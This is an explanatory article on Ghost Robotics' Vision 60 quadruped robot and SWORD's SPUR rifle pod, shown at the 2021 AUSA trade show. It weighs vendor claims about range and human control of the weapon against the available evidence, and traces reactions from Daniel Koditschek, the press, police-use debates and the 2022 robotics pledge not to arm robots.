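# Rifle-armed Ghost Robotics quadrupeds, from the 2021 SPUR exhibit to US special operations trials

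## The Vision 60 robot, remote weapon stations and degrees of human control

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes four-legged robots and sells them mainly to armed forces. Its main product, the Vision 60, is a little bigger than most dogs. The company and the US military also call it a Q-UGV, short for quadrupedal unmanned ground vehicle. It usually carries cameras and other sensors, but in October 2021 one appeared at a US Army trade show with a rifle on its back. Other versions with guns have followed, and the Marine Corps' special operations command (MARSOC), the Army and US Special Operations Command have examined armed Vision 60s.

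It is fairly easy to learn which gun a given robot carried, but harder and more important to learn how much of the work of shooting was done by a person and how much by software.

### From a Penn laboratory to a Korean arms maker

Ghost Robotics founders Avik De and Gavin Kenneally met as doctoral students in the GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, according to *In the GRASP of Death*, an article in the Penn student magazine *34th Street*. Their supervisor was Daniel Koditschek, who studies how legged machines move. Penn Engineering's *Introducing Ghost Robotics and Minitaur* presented the company as a spin-off from that work. Ghost Robotics dates its formal launch to 2015, with Jiren Parikh, later its chief executive, as the third partner. De and Kenneally had found the legged robots of the time too fragile and too expensive to sell, and their first product,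 the small Minitaur, was meant to be sturdier.

The US military was funding research on four-legged robots before Ghost Robotics existed. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) traces advances in four-legged walking to research funded by the Army Research Laboratory and other military programmes. Kenneally worked on the Army-funded project at Penn, and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree drew on the same research for its most successful robots. Koditschek told 34th Street Magazine that roughly 85% of his career funding had come from the Department of Defense. Ghost Robotics' first contract came from the Naval Special Warfare Command, the Navy's special operations arm.

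In a November 2022 statement about a lawsuit by its competitor Boston Dynamics, Ghost Robotics (2022) named as customers the US Air Force, Army and special forces, along with Britain, Australia, Israel, Germany, Singapore and the South Korean presidential office. On an undated page of its website, the company advertises more than 25 national security customers and more than 450 robots shipped. These are the company's own counts, and a customer may have bought a fleet or only tried out two robots.

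Evaluation means that a unit tests equipment to see whether it is useful, while fielding means that a service issues it to units as part of their kit. Roaten reports in *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV* that Kenneally, by then chief executive, conceded in December 2025 that the US military still had no requirement for four-legged robots. In Pentagon usage, a requirement is a formal finding that the forces need something, and the military normally doesn't make large purchases without one.

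The South Korean arms manufacturer LIG Nex1 has controlled Ghost Robotics since July 2024. It bought 60% of the company for $240 million, valuing the whole at $400 million (Ghost Robotics, 2024). LIG Nex1 partnered with a Korean private equity firm, and the US government committee that vets foreign investments approved the deal, according to Daum's *LIG Nex1 acquires 60% stake in Ghost Robotics* (2024). LIG Nex1 has since renamed itself LIG Defense & Aerospace. Naval News' *LIG to Expand Guided Rocket Offerings in the U.S* (2026) reported that it showed guided rockets to potential American buyers in April 2026.

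### What the robot can carry and where it works

Ghost Robotics' product page, *Versatility in Motion*, lists the Vision 60's mass as 51 kg and its standing height as 68.5 cm. The robot walks at 0.9 metres per second and sprints at 2.4. A full battery lasts 3.15 hours of continuous walking, or about 10 km, and 21 hours standing still with the sensors and radio on. Older descriptions give a top speed of 3 metres per second, which the company now lists as a target. Steinberg (2026), in *Philly’s Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, put the price at around $160,000.

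The important figure for arming the Vision 60 is its 10 kg payload, which has to cover the gun, ammunition, powered mount, sight and any extra computer or radio. An ordinary rifle with a full magazine weighs roughly 4 kg.

James Honicker of Ghost Robotics explained in Electronic Design's *Working Dog[bot]* (2023) that civilian and military customers buy the same Vision 60 model and add the equipment they need. Its back has power and data sockets and takes the standard rail that soldiers use to attach sights and lights to rifles. The company classes the bare machine as an industrial robot, outside US arms export rules. Any weapon is added later and often comes from another firm, so a description of the Vision 60 alone explains little about how an armed one works.

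Most of the Vision 60's publicly reported uses involve no weapon. At Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, the 325th Security Forces Squadron was already using unarmed Q-UGVs on a small scale by October 2021, according to The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs (Updated)*. Major Jordan Criss, who commanded the squadron, expected the robots to serve as "an extra set of eyes and ears" around the base. In Air Force tests, operators watched the robots' video on a tablet, through a mapping app that troops also use for other purposes. Ghost Robotics' *Robots in the Real World* describes how Japanese forces sent Vision 60s to scout evacuation routes after the 2024 Noto earthquake and how Canadian Nuclear Labs used one to map radiation. In August 2025, the Pennsylvania State Police drove one around a house in Wilkes-Barre where an armed suspect was holding out, and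 began ramming the back door with it. Kenneally told Steinberg that the distraction helped officers get in safely.

### Walking without cameras

Each of the robot's four legs has three motors, and the robot keeps its balance largely by measuring the load on them. When a foot hits the ground, the force travels up the leg to the motors, which draw more current to resist it. Honicker told Electronic Design that the software combines this spike in current with data from an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration. The software uses both to work out how the foot landed and how far the body is tilting, then adjusts the legs.

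The torque of an electric motor is close to proportional to its current, so current can stand in for a force sensor. For a leg with three joints, ignoring the leg's own weight and motion, τ = JᵀF, where τ is the three joint torques, F is the force at the foot, and J is a matrix that depends only on the leg's dimensions and present joint angles. The computer calculates τ from the currents and J from the angles, then solves for F. This gives the strength and direction of the ground's push without any image of the ground.

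The method is useful because it is fast. In a 2020 interview that The War Zone quoted, Parikh said the robot computes these forces "at 2,000 calculations per second per leg". A walking Vision 60 advances less than half a millimetre in the half a millisecond between calculations, so a slip is still tiny when the correction begins. The figure is the vendor's, and it is unclear what Parikh counted as one calculation, but work outside the company supports the principle. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Cheetah 3, a robot that gets its leg forces straight from the motors and jumps onto a table without cameras, according to MIT News.

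Ghost Robotics calls this way of walking "blind mode". Parikh said the company switches off the other sensors when the robot climbs stairs or runs, because a customer's robot has to keep going if a camera fails. Cameras and depth sensors still help the robot place its feet on stairs and avoid obstacles.

All of this automation works rather well, but none of it concerns people as targets. A Vision 60 could walk flawlessly without any software that can recognise a person. The balance software takes in currents, angles and tilt and outputs twelve torques. If they are wrong, the robot visibly falls over. Choosing a target starts from a camera image and requires a judgement about a person: whether he is a soldier, whether he is surrendering, and whether anyone may shoot him at all. No sensor on the robot measures whether that judgement was right.

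In practice the robot does have some autonomy. Besides walking, it can navigate by itself, either repeating a route an operator has recorded or walking between points the operator has marked on a map, which is called waypoint navigation. It can also pick out people and vehicles in its video, mark them on the operator's map and send an alert to a security centre. This is ordinary work for an unarmed guard robot, but detecting people and vehicles is also a first step towards selecting targets for a weapon. A brochure's description of the robot as autonomous is therefore unclear unless it specifies which tasks the robot does by itself.

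### A gun at the end of a radio link

A remote weapon station is a powered gun mount that a person operates from a distance. Armies have long put them on vehicles so that the gunner can sit inside the armour. One motor turns the gun left and right, and another raises and lowers it. A camera moves with the barrel, often alongside a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. A radio link carries video to the operator's screen and commands back to the mount. The operator aims with a joystick, using an on-screen crosshair that marks where the bullet should go at a given range. A separate control works the trigger electrically, usually behind a safety switch.

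Mobility Engineering's *Robotic Rifle* described SPUR, the rifle pod from the 2021 trade show, as one of a family of remote-operated weapons for aircraft, boats and fixed posts as well as ground vehicles, so this arrangement does not depend on a legged robot.

Controlling the weapon entirely by hand over a radio link is hard. If the video arrives a quarter of a second late, a man running at four metres per second is already a metre from where the screen shows him, and the robot may be moving too. Software that finds a figure in the video and keeps the gun on it is therefore appealing. The War Zone observed in 2021 that gunsights able to detect and lock on to a target were already commercially available, and that an operator could still decide whether to shoot.

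### Six tasks and three ways to share them

An engagement, the use of a weapon against one target, consists of six tasks. The usual terms for human control describe different ways to divide these tasks between people and machines.

| Task | Teleoperation | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move: bring the gun to where it can shoot | Person steers | Person steers, or robot follows a set route | Person steers, or robot follows a set route |
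| Detect: notice a possible target | Person, from the video | Usually software | Software |
| Track: keep hold of it as it moves | Person | Usually software | Software |
| Aim: point the barrel, allowing for range and motion | Person | Usually software | Software |
| Decide: settle whether to shoot | Person | Person, for each engagement | Software, within limits a person set earlier; a person can stop it |
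| Fire: release the shot | Person | Person, or software after approval | Software |

Teleoperation is direct control by a person at a distance. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that engagement, and on the loop if the weapon can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Strictly speaking, a teleoperated gun also has a human in the loop, since only the operator can fire it. The separate term is useful because software that finds targets and aims takes over much of what a teleoperator does. The row for movement is little help in determining how the gun is controlled. A robot can walk its own route while a person works the gun entirely by hand, or a person can steer the robot step by step while software runs the gun.

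Suppose an armed robot is watching a gate at night, and a guard sits at a screen in a hut 300 metres away. A figure comes up the road with something long in one hand.

Under teleoperation, the guard has to notice a person on the screen, aim the gun, keep the crosshair on the person as they move, work out whether they are carrying a rifle or a shovel, and decide whether to fire. If the guard is asleep, the system does not respond and the person can walk through the gate.

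With a human in the loop, software detects the figure in the video, draws a box around it and turns the gun to follow it. The system then waits for the guard to approve or refuse the shot, so it won't fire if the guard is asleep. But the guard now makes only one judgement, and its quality depends on how clear the picture is, how many seconds the guard has to look at it, and whether seeing the box has already partly swayed the decision.

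With a human on the loop, someone decides in the afternoon that the software may engage anyone who crosses a certain line after dark carrying what it classifies as a weapon. When a person who fits that description crosses the line, the gun fires unless the guard presses the stop button in time. If the guard is dozing, the gun fires even if the object is a shovel.

Losing the radio link has much the same effect as the operator falling asleep. A gun that needs human approval for each engagement stops firing, but one that needs only supervision can keep firing with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made it shut down when it loses contact.

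A manufacturer's general assurances seldom make clear which arrangement applies. Kenneally told 34th Street Magazine that "the robot's chain of command starts—and ends—with people", which would be true in every version of the gate example. Ghost Robotics holds that elected governments should set the rules for armed robots and points to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

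### What the evidence can bear

Public evidence about the armed Vision 60s varies widely in reliability. A trade-show exhibit shows that somebody built the system and hopes to sell it, but very little about whether it works. The only account of how the controls operate is often an interview with the vendor, who benefits if the answer sounds good. An official statement deserves more trust because it commits the service that issues it, but press officers word these statements narrowly, and they support no more than their exact wording. A photograph with a known date and unit shows which gun was on which robot and where, but usually not who or what was aiming. A contract shows what a government agreed to pay for, but not whether it was used. A safety test comes closest to an independent check, but only on the hazards its testers chose to examine, such as accidental firing. A weapon could pass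 one whether its operator had to pull the trigger, had to approve firing or could only stop it.

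## The SPUR rifle pod at the 2021 Army trade show

A Vision 60 first appeared in public with a rifle in Washington, at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), a private organisation that supports the Army. Arms companies show their products to officers at the meeting. At the one held from 11 to 13 October 2021, Ghost Robotics exhibited a Vision 60 with a gun pod on the middle of its back. The pod, called the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle (SPUR), came from SWORD Defense Systems, a specialist rifle maker in Nevada that also uses the name SWORD International. SWORD stands for Special Warfare Operations Research and Development, and the company says its people are veterans of US special operations.

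On the show's opening day, Ghost Robotics tweeted a photograph of the "Latest lethality 6.5 #creedmoor sniper payload" and tagged US Special Operations Command. New Atlas' *Robot dogs don't look as cute with night-vision sniper rifles on board* reproduced the post. Text at the company's stand advertised the robot for scouting, patrolling bases, bomb disposal, checking for chemical or nuclear hazards, and "lethality", according to Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*.

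According to *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021), the company had already shown robots with a disruptor, a shotgun-like device that bomb technicians use to disable explosives. The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs* treats SPUR, a gun for shooting people, as the first actual weapon on one of the company's robots.

### A gun that could not fire

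Visitors to the show almost certainly saw a disabled weapon. AUSA's rules for its 2018 and 2025 meetings required exhibitors to keep real firearms inoperable for as long as the guns were in the convention centre, and an undated version of the rules also bans live ammunition in any gun on display. The 2021 rules were very probably the same.

The exhibit shows that SWORD had built a pod that fits on a Vision 60, but not whether the trigger worked, the radio link held, or a bullet would have gone where the operator aimed. The War Zone's reporter could not tell how the gun was arranged inside the pod, how much ammunition it held, or how hard it would be to reload.

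Everything else about SPUR comes from what its makers wrote or told journalists.

### The product card that Ghost Robotics disowned

Much of the early coverage drew on a product card that circulated during the show. According to the card, SPUR could fire accurately out to 1,200 metres, and an operator could remotely load the first round, clear the chamber and make the gun safe.

The War Zone at first named Ghost Robotics as its source for the remote commands. It changed its article to credit the card after the company told the site it had not provided the card. BroBible's *‘Black Mirror’ IRL* quoted the original wording before the correction. TechSpot also named Ghost Robotics as the source, and Popular Science wrote that "Ghost promises" the long range.

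The correction concerns only who supplied the card. Ghost Robotics denied supplying it but is not on record as disputing anything printed there, and the company had advertised the same gun on Twitter that week. The card's most likely author is SWORD, whose website listed the same range and commands in a passage that DroneDJ's *SPUR rifle app adds sniper fire to robot dog’s bag of tricks* (2021) quoted at length.

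SWORD Defense Systems made both claims in a press release on 20 October, *SWORD Defense Launches Cutting-Edge Technology Proven to Increase Survivability* (2021). The range and the remote commands are therefore SWORD's claims, regardless of who printed the card. The headline uses the word "Proven", but the text mentions no trial, no unit that used the gun and no rounds fired. Mobility Engineering later ran the release almost word for word, toning down the robot's "unmatched" manoeuvrability to "superior", so its article does not independently confirm the claims.

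### What SWORD published about the pod

The press release doesn't list the weight, magazine size or zoom. Those figures come from SWORD's website and specification sheet, as reported in articles such as Kinsey's *Robot Dogs Are Now Equipped With Sniper Rifles* and SlashGear's *Robotic Dogs Get Their Own Remote-Controlled Night Vision Sniper Rifle*.

| Feature | Published figure | Where it comes from |
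|---|---|---|
| Cartridge | 6.5 mm Creedmoor | SWORD's press release; Ghost Robotics' tweet |
| Precision fire | Up to 1,200 m | Product card; SWORD's website and press release |
| Remote commands | Chamber, clear, fire, make safe | SWORD's website and press release; the card, in part |
| Magazine | 10 rounds | SWORD, through DroneDJ, Kinsey, New Atlas and SlashGear |
| Daylight camera | 30x optical zoom | SWORD, through the same four |
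| Thermal camera | 640 × 512 pixels, view 18 degrees wide | SlashGear |
| Weight | 17 lb (7.7 kg) | New Atlas, crediting both makers |

SWORD probably did advertise the magazine and zoom details, since several outlets copied them independently. The weight is less certain. New Atlas credited it to the makers, but the same article placed the exhibit at a different conference, in Georgia, while including a tweet that invited people to see it in Washington.

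Still, a weight of 17 lb is plausible. Testifying to a congressional subcommittee as Ghost Robotics' chief executive, Kenneally (2023) said the robot could carry 22 lb, which matches the 10 kg on the company's product page. The pod would use about three quarters of that and leave 5 lb for anything else. DroneDJ put the payload at 31 lb, which would leave far more room, but it gave the same number for Boston Dynamics' Spot and may have mixed up the two robots.

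The remote commands to chamber and clear the rifle make the robot safer to handle. Chambering a round means moving it from the magazine into the barrel, ready to fire. If an operator can do this from a distance, the robot can walk to its position with an empty chamber, so a fall on the stairs cannot set off a shot. Clearing means emptying the chamber or removing a jam. SWORD pointed out on its website that the operator could unload the gun before anyone went to collect the robot.

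### What 1,200 metres asks of a robot on legs

The range claim is the one that a reader can test with a little geometry. If the barrel points slightly the wrong way, the bullet lands to one side of the target by

miss = distance × tan(aiming error).

At 1,200 m, an angular error of 0.1 degree moves a shot about 2.1 m off target (1,200 × tan 0.1°), and an error of 0.02 degree moves it about 0.4 m. A person's shoulders are roughly half a metre across, so a shot aimed at the middle of the chest misses if it is more than 25 cm off to either side. The largest sideways error that still hits is therefore about 0.012 degree.

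A robot standing on four legs can easily tip by more than that. If its front and rear feet are 60 cm apart and the front feet sink one millimetre into soft ground, the body tilts by about 0.1 degree and the shot lands some two metres low. To keep the miss under 0.4 m, the robot's two ends must stay level to within about 0.2 mm, the thickness of two sheets of paper. The same geometry applies to a soldier lying behind a rifle on a bipod, but the support is much steadier.

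The operator can correct a steady tilt, because the sight tilts with the gun and the crosshair visibly moves off the target. Small movements in the instant before the shot are harder to correct. The constant motor adjustments that keep a Vision 60 balanced can also move a gun fixed to its back. SWORD wrote that it had picked the robot partly for "enhanced adaptive articulation for stable targeting", which suggests that the legs were meant to help hold the gun still, but it did not publish how still they held it. A robot that lowered its belly to the ground before shooting would avoid much of this movement, but it would lose most of its height and perhaps its view of the target.

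Recoil mainly makes a second shot difficult. The first bullet has left the barrel before the robot moves much, but the gun must then return to within a few hundredths of a degree of its original aim. New Atlas expected recoil to cause little trouble because people have spent years shoving similar robots with brooms and hockey sticks, but those shoves tested only whether the robots stayed upright.

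Even a perfectly still robot would have little margin for error at 1,200 m. Makers of precision rifles commonly promise groups of shots one minute of angle (a sixtieth of a degree) across, which is 35 cm at that distance. Wind and any mistake about the distance add to the error. The bullet is in the air for about two seconds, long enough for a person walking across the line of fire to cover nearly three metres.

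At night, the camera limits the SPUR's useful range more than the gun does. The thermal camera's view is 18 degrees wide, which at 1,200 m covers 2 × 1,200 × tan 9° ≈ 380 m, or about 0.6 m for each of its 640 horizontal pixels. A standing person would be one pixel wide and three high. An operator might notice a warm speck, but could not tell a soldier from a farmer or see whether he had his hands up. New Atlas reported that the thermal camera had a 30x zoom, which would have solved this, but the specification that Kinsey quoted puts the zoom on the daylight camera. The same calculation can't be done for the daylight camera, because "30x" is only the ratio between its widest and narrowest views, and SWORD's published figures include neither.

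None of this makes SWORD's 1,200 m claim false, and the company worded it fairly carefully. Its website credited the range to the cartridge, saying that being "Chambered in 6.5 Creedmoor" allows for precision fire at that distance. This is a reasonable statement about the ammunition. Popular Science explained that the Creedmoor was designed for long-range target shooting and that special operations snipers had adopted it.

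Later coverage presented the range as something the robot could do. New Atlas described it as "capable of nailing targets" at 1.2 km, and Kinsey calculated that the robot was effective from 13 football fields away. Supporting those claims would require published data on how many rounds a Vision 60 had fired with the pod, at what distance, how far they landed from the point of aim, and whether the robot was standing up. Neither SWORD nor Ghost Robotics released any firing data.

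### Who worked the gun

The makers were much clearer about who controlled the weapon than about how accurate it was. Ghost Robotics told The War Zone that the weapon, in its form at the time, was entirely operator-controlled and had no autonomous capabilities. On 14 October, *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* quoted Jiren Parikh, then the company's chief executive, as saying, "There is a human controlling the weapon, there is no autonomy or AI." Five days later, Popular Science added an update from the company saying that a person had to operate both the gun and the robot manually, and that the robot's limited autonomy was for avoiding obstacles and walking between waypoints.

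If accurate, these statements mean that a person controls at least the gun remotely. It is unclear how a robot that needs manual operation could also walk between waypoints by itself, unless the company meant that the ordinary Vision 60 can do this and the armed one may not. DroneDJ understood it that way and reported that a person had to steer the robot whenever it carried SPUR. If DroneDJ was wrong, the robot could in principle walk a set route with a rifle on its back while its operator looked at something else. It still would not choose anyone to shoot, but nobody would be watching if the gun went off by accident.

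SWORD used a weaker phrase in its press release, saying that SPUR "cannot engage any actions without a human-in-the-loop". That would also be true of a weapon whose software did everything except approve the shot. The rest of the release fits Ghost Robotics' account, since SWORD described a trained service member who sends the commands from a control station and aims with a crosshair on a screen. SWORD called the crosshair "adaptive", which presumably means that it shifts to allow for distance. If so, the software would help slightly with aiming but not with choosing a target.

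There is decent reason to believe the companies on this point, even though both stood to gain from reassuring a nervous public. A trigger that a person operates by radio is far easier to build than software that picks out people, and a firm with working target-recognition software would normally advertise it to military buyers, which neither company did. But Ghost Robotics qualified its statement with "in its present form," which doesn't rule out a different later version.

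SWORD wrote that "Software and hardware safeties exist" to stop the gun from working without direct operator involvement, but it did not describe them or publish any test of them. It also wrote that the design adhered strictly to US government policies, without naming a policy or anyone who had checked compliance.

A convincing test for unintended shots would need many trials. If the chance of an unintended shot in any one trial is p, the chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n clean trials a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in n. Three hundred clean trials would still be compatible with an accidental shot once in every hundred. The trials would also have to include the conditions in which safeties tend to fail, such as a hard fall, a dying battery or a radio link that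 drops out just after the operator has loaded a round.

SWORD said that the link "exceeds military encryption standards". Encryption makes it hard for an enemy to read the video or forge a command to fire, but it doesn't prevent jamming, in which an enemy drowns out the signal with noise. Popular Science raised jamming as a way to turn the robot into a liability. Under the makers' description, a jammed SPUR should stop shooting. SWORD did not explain whether it would also make itself safe or keep a round in the chamber until someone retrieved it.

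### Assault rifles, snipers and autonomy in the headlines

The War Zone's headline called the weapon an "assault rifle", which is wrong by the usual definition. An assault rifle can fire automatically and uses a cartridge of intermediate power, such as the 5.56 mm round of the American M16. SPUR's 6.5 mm Creedmoor is a full-size rifle cartridge that fits the same magazines as the larger 7.62 mm NATO round. SWORD did not advertise automatic fire, and TechSpot called the weapon semi-automatic, meaning that it fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. The mistake may have arisen because SWORD also sells rifles derived from the M16 family.

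Journalists and Ghost Robotics, in its tweet, both used the word "sniper", but it describes SPUR only loosely. The cartridge and zoom camera suit long-range shooting, and Parikh talked about the robot taking up positions for sniper shots. But SWORD also proposed SPUR for "first entry", going into a building ahead of the soldiers, where the target may be on the other side of a room. Nobody has published evidence that the rifle has hit distant targets from the back of a robot, as a sniper rifle would need to do.

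The confusion over "autonomous" did more harm. BroBible's headline described "Semi-Autonomous Robot Dogs" carrying the rifles, which was accurate about how the robots walked but didn't explain how the rifles were fired. Stuff (2021) added to the confusion by using SPUR, the name of the rifle pod, for the whole robot, though it noted that this was "not quite an autonomous killer robot". The Conversation later explained correctly that the robot is semi-autonomous but an operator fully controls the weapon.

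At least one outlet wrongly reported that SPUR used artificial intelligence. The War Zone had speculated that a future version could use AI to detect and lock on to threats, but added that neither company had said it was working on this. The Defense Post's *Robot Dogs With Assault Rifles Unveiled at AUSA 2021 Convention* presented this speculation as fact, describing the weapon as already "based on artificial intelligence" and able to detect and lock on to threats. The same article said the rifle had a sound suppressor, where The War Zone had said only that the gun looked as if it could take one.

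### No known buyer

SWORD's website called SPUR "the future of unmanned weapon systems, and that future is now". But in an interview with Neumann after the show, in *Give a dog a gun*, the head of Ghost Robotics, Parikh, suggested that the product was not ready for delivery. He expected armed legged robots to be mainly for special forces in the US and official approval to take years. He added that nobody would see "operability of a weapon" on the company's legged robots for the time being, though he thought they would in years to come. He may have meant that the gun did not yet work on the robot, or only that no force was using one.

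New Atlas could not establish in 2021 whether SPUR had any buyers. More than a year later, SWORD's president, Jeremy Elrod, said in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023) that the armed robot was for sale only to military clients and was "many, many years" away from police use, if the police ever got it at all. He named no client. He said SWORD had wanted to "push the envelope a little bit" and start a conversation, which makes SPUR sound more like a demonstration than a product being manufactured in quantity.

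There is no public record of a sale, contract or military trial of SPUR. Parikh said in October 2021 that customers had chosen the Vision 60 for its ability to cross difficult ground and reach a firing position, which could mean that some force had asked for the gun, but he did not identify one. According to the company's timeline, *Robots Are Only Useful If They Live Up To Their Potential*, Ghost Robotics had sold the unarmed robot to the Army's special operations command by 2018. But buying a Vision 60 does not imply buying a rifle for it, and the timeline's entry for 2021 and 2022 lists better sensors, a waterproofing rating and ten Air Force research contracts without mentioning SPUR.

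Kenneally did not mention SPUR in Congress either. He told the subcommittee in 2023 that Vision 60s were guarding eight Air Force bases and could help find drugs and stranded migrants at the border. His silence is only weak evidence that SPUR was never tried, because a chief executive courting legislators has reasons to leave out a gun, and special operations units can test equipment without announcing it.

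The later publicly documented armed versions used other guns. In July 2023 the Army told Janes that it was looking at fitting its new infantry rifle, the XM7, to a Vision 60. Poulson's *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding* describes a Ghost Robotics promotional video in which a robot shoots two armed men with a SIG Sauer rifle in a powered mount from AimLock, a Colorado company.

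## How roboticists, companies and the public reacted

People reacted to the armed Vision 60 in posts and headlines within days, and in signed statements over the following years. The popular posts show that some people were upset, but not how many. The signed statements tie a named person or company to an argument that others can check. Researchers have also surveyed the public about autonomous weapons in general. Those surveys can measure how common a view of such weapons is, but not what people think of the armed Vision 60 in particular.

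### Posts and headlines

Several early reactions compared the robot to *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. BroBible made the comparison in a headline, and a commenter on the forum MetaFilter made it on 18 October 2021 in the thread *Also a super soaker, filled with soapy water* (2021). The commenter was replying to a user who had complained about Boston Dynamics' "murderbots", and said that people angry at companies for bringing the series to life should "pick the right ones", since Ghost Robotics had made this robot. Seventeen users marked the reply as a favourite.

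In July 2022, a video appeared of a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree firing a weapon. Alexander Atamanov, a Russian hoverbike maker, had reportedly fitted the weapon (Military Times, 2022). That October, six robotics companies promised not to arm their products, saying they were responding to videos of people putting weapons on commercially available robots (Contreras, 2022, *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*).

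### Koditschek's letter to Ghost Robotics

Daniel Koditschek, the Penn professor who supervised both founders' doctorates, wrote an open letter to the company's chief executive in November 2021. He asked Ghost Robotics to remove every reference to him and his laboratory from its website and literature. The Philadelphia news site Billy Penn and the *Petition to Shut Down Ghost Robotics*, which activists wrote in 2024, quote from the letter.

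Koditschek began his letter with his own link to the company, calling the armed robot "an affront to my research team" and writing that his "formerly proud connection" to the firm now affected his reputation. The company's website still calls him a "famed legged roboticist". A year after the letter, Ghost Robotics praised "the esteemed Prof. Dan Koditschek" in its statement about the Boston Dynamics lawsuit and cited his patent on an early legged robot. People also continued to move from his laboratory, Kodlab, to the company, including a 2023 doctoral graduate listed on Kodlab's *Postdoctoral Researchers* page.

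This gives Koditschek a good reason to want his name off the website, but it does not show that arming the robot was wrong. Critics could also reply that he should have seen it coming. He had taken Pentagon money since 1996, including just over $10 million since 2017, according to 34th Street Magazine, and the company had pursued military work from the start. He has partly conceded the point, telling the magazine that long before the dispute he had begun to worry that he had "miscalculated" in thinking he could ignore what his research might lead to.

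Koditschek's central claim was that putting guns on small, agile and eventually common legged machines "transgresses a crucial ethical barrier". No experiment can settle whether such a barrier exists, but the machines' agility and how common they become can be checked. SPUR was not the first remote-controlled ground gun, since the arms company QinetiQ was already selling a ground robot that could carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher. Legs, however, let an armed robot climb stairs, cross rubble and reach the upstairs rooms of people's homes. Ghost Robotics says it has shipped only a few hundred of its robots, most of them presumably unarmed, and they are expensive. The "eventual ubiquity" Koditschek wrote of is more plausible for cheaper robots from other makers than for the Vision 60.

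He also warned about swarms in the letter. 34th Street Magazine wrote that he had called the company's robots "weapons of mass destruction", but in the petition's extract the sentence starts with "If hundreds of platforms are operated in this manner" and is about robots that coordinate with each other autonomously. The trade show exhibit was a single robot whose makers said a person controlled the gun, and nobody has shown that any customer owns hundreds of armed ones.

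In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A swarm of 300 robots, each with SPUR's ten-round magazine, would carry 3,000 bullets. Even if every bullet killed someone, the death toll would be on the scale of the worst chemical attacks and far below that of a nuclear bomb on a city.

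The better argument for the label is that a swarm would let very few people kill a great many. Three hundred teleoperated guns need roughly 300 operators. If software finds the targets and a person takes ten seconds to approve each shot, that person can approve 360 shots an hour. If the software decides by itself, the number of operators no longer limits the number of shots. But this argument depends on autonomy and numbers, so it applies at least as well to flying drones, and it supports limits on autonomous swarms much more strongly than a ban on one remote-controlled rifle.

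### From the army to the police

Koditschek worried about who would get the technology next. He wrote that military equipment often reaches "civilian authorities and police forces", and that the law may not adequately constrain how they use it.

Since 1990 the Pentagon's surplus programme has passed on equipment originally worth nearly $8 billion to American police. A spokeswoman for the agency in charge told Carpenter that it strips any weapons from robots before they go to local forces. Police can still add weapons themselves. In 2016, Dallas officers fixed plastic explosive to a bomb disposal robot, drove it towards a man believed to have shot and killed five officers, and detonated it. The explosion killed him, and a grand jury declined to indict the officers involved. As of February 2023, this was the only known case of local American police killing someone with a robot.

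Public opposition has sometimes restrained police use of lethal robots where the law did not. In late 2022, San Francisco police asked for permission to use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no better option existed. The city's supervisors backed the policy in the first of two votes, then sent it back to committee after a week of protest and a letter from 51 organisations. Oakland's police dropped an idea for a robot that fired shotgun rounds. Both cities are liberal, and no federal agency tracks the use of robots to kill or injure suspects, so these cases are weak evidence about the rest of the country.

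SWORD's president, Jeremy Elrod, expected police use of the armed robot to be many years off. He also told Carpenter in 2023 that when police agencies approach him about armed robots, as some evidently had, he stresses extensive training and detailed rules on the use of force. "We're not some kind of Bond villains over here", he said. His refusal to sell to police is a business decision that SWORD could reverse without anyone else's approval.

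### Koditschek's later view

In the same month as Koditschek's letter, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021), in *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, proposed that roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and others draft ethical guidelines for designers and users of military robots. Koditschek did not call for an end to military robotics in response to SPUR. The three had held a symposium in May 2021, five months before the trade show, and planned another at a robotics conference in 2022. Koditschek has since said that these efforts gained less traction than he had hoped.

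In spring 2024 he co-moderated the keynote discussion at a conference on autonomous weapons at a Penn centre. According to The Baffler's *War Machine Learning*, he kept asking whether the speed of AI-assisted targeting was bad for the law of armed conflict. Ghost Robotics lists a 2024 conference at the same centre among its contributions to the ethical debate.

By April 2026 he was kinder to the company. "I'm quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position," he told 34th Street Magazine. He argued that the company can't direct how the military uses its robots, any more than a carmaker can with its cars. He refused to judge arms manufacturers, just as he would not judge people fighting for their freedom in Ukraine. He also said he was "horrified by the use of robots in warfare in general" and expected democratic politics to set the limits.

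So he still dislikes armed robots but now puts the responsibility mainly on the government and voters. The comparison with cars is only partly convincing. In 2021 he objected to the company's "active partnership" in creating an armed quadruped, and Ghost Robotics had itself exhibited and advertised the rifle on its robot. A carmaker that exhibited and advertised an armed pickup truck would be doing more than losing control of its product after the sale. He neither retracts the letter nor answers this point in the interview.

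### The 2022 pledge

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies published a joint promise not to arm their robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists the other five as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. The full text, in Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, is narrower in scope than most headlines suggested.

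| What the companies promised | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| Not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them | They did not define "general-purpose", and other kinds of robot fall outside the promise |
| Not to support others in doing so | A buyer may be able to add a gun without help |
| To review customers' intended uses "when possible" | They set no standard for a review and no penalty for a customer who lies |
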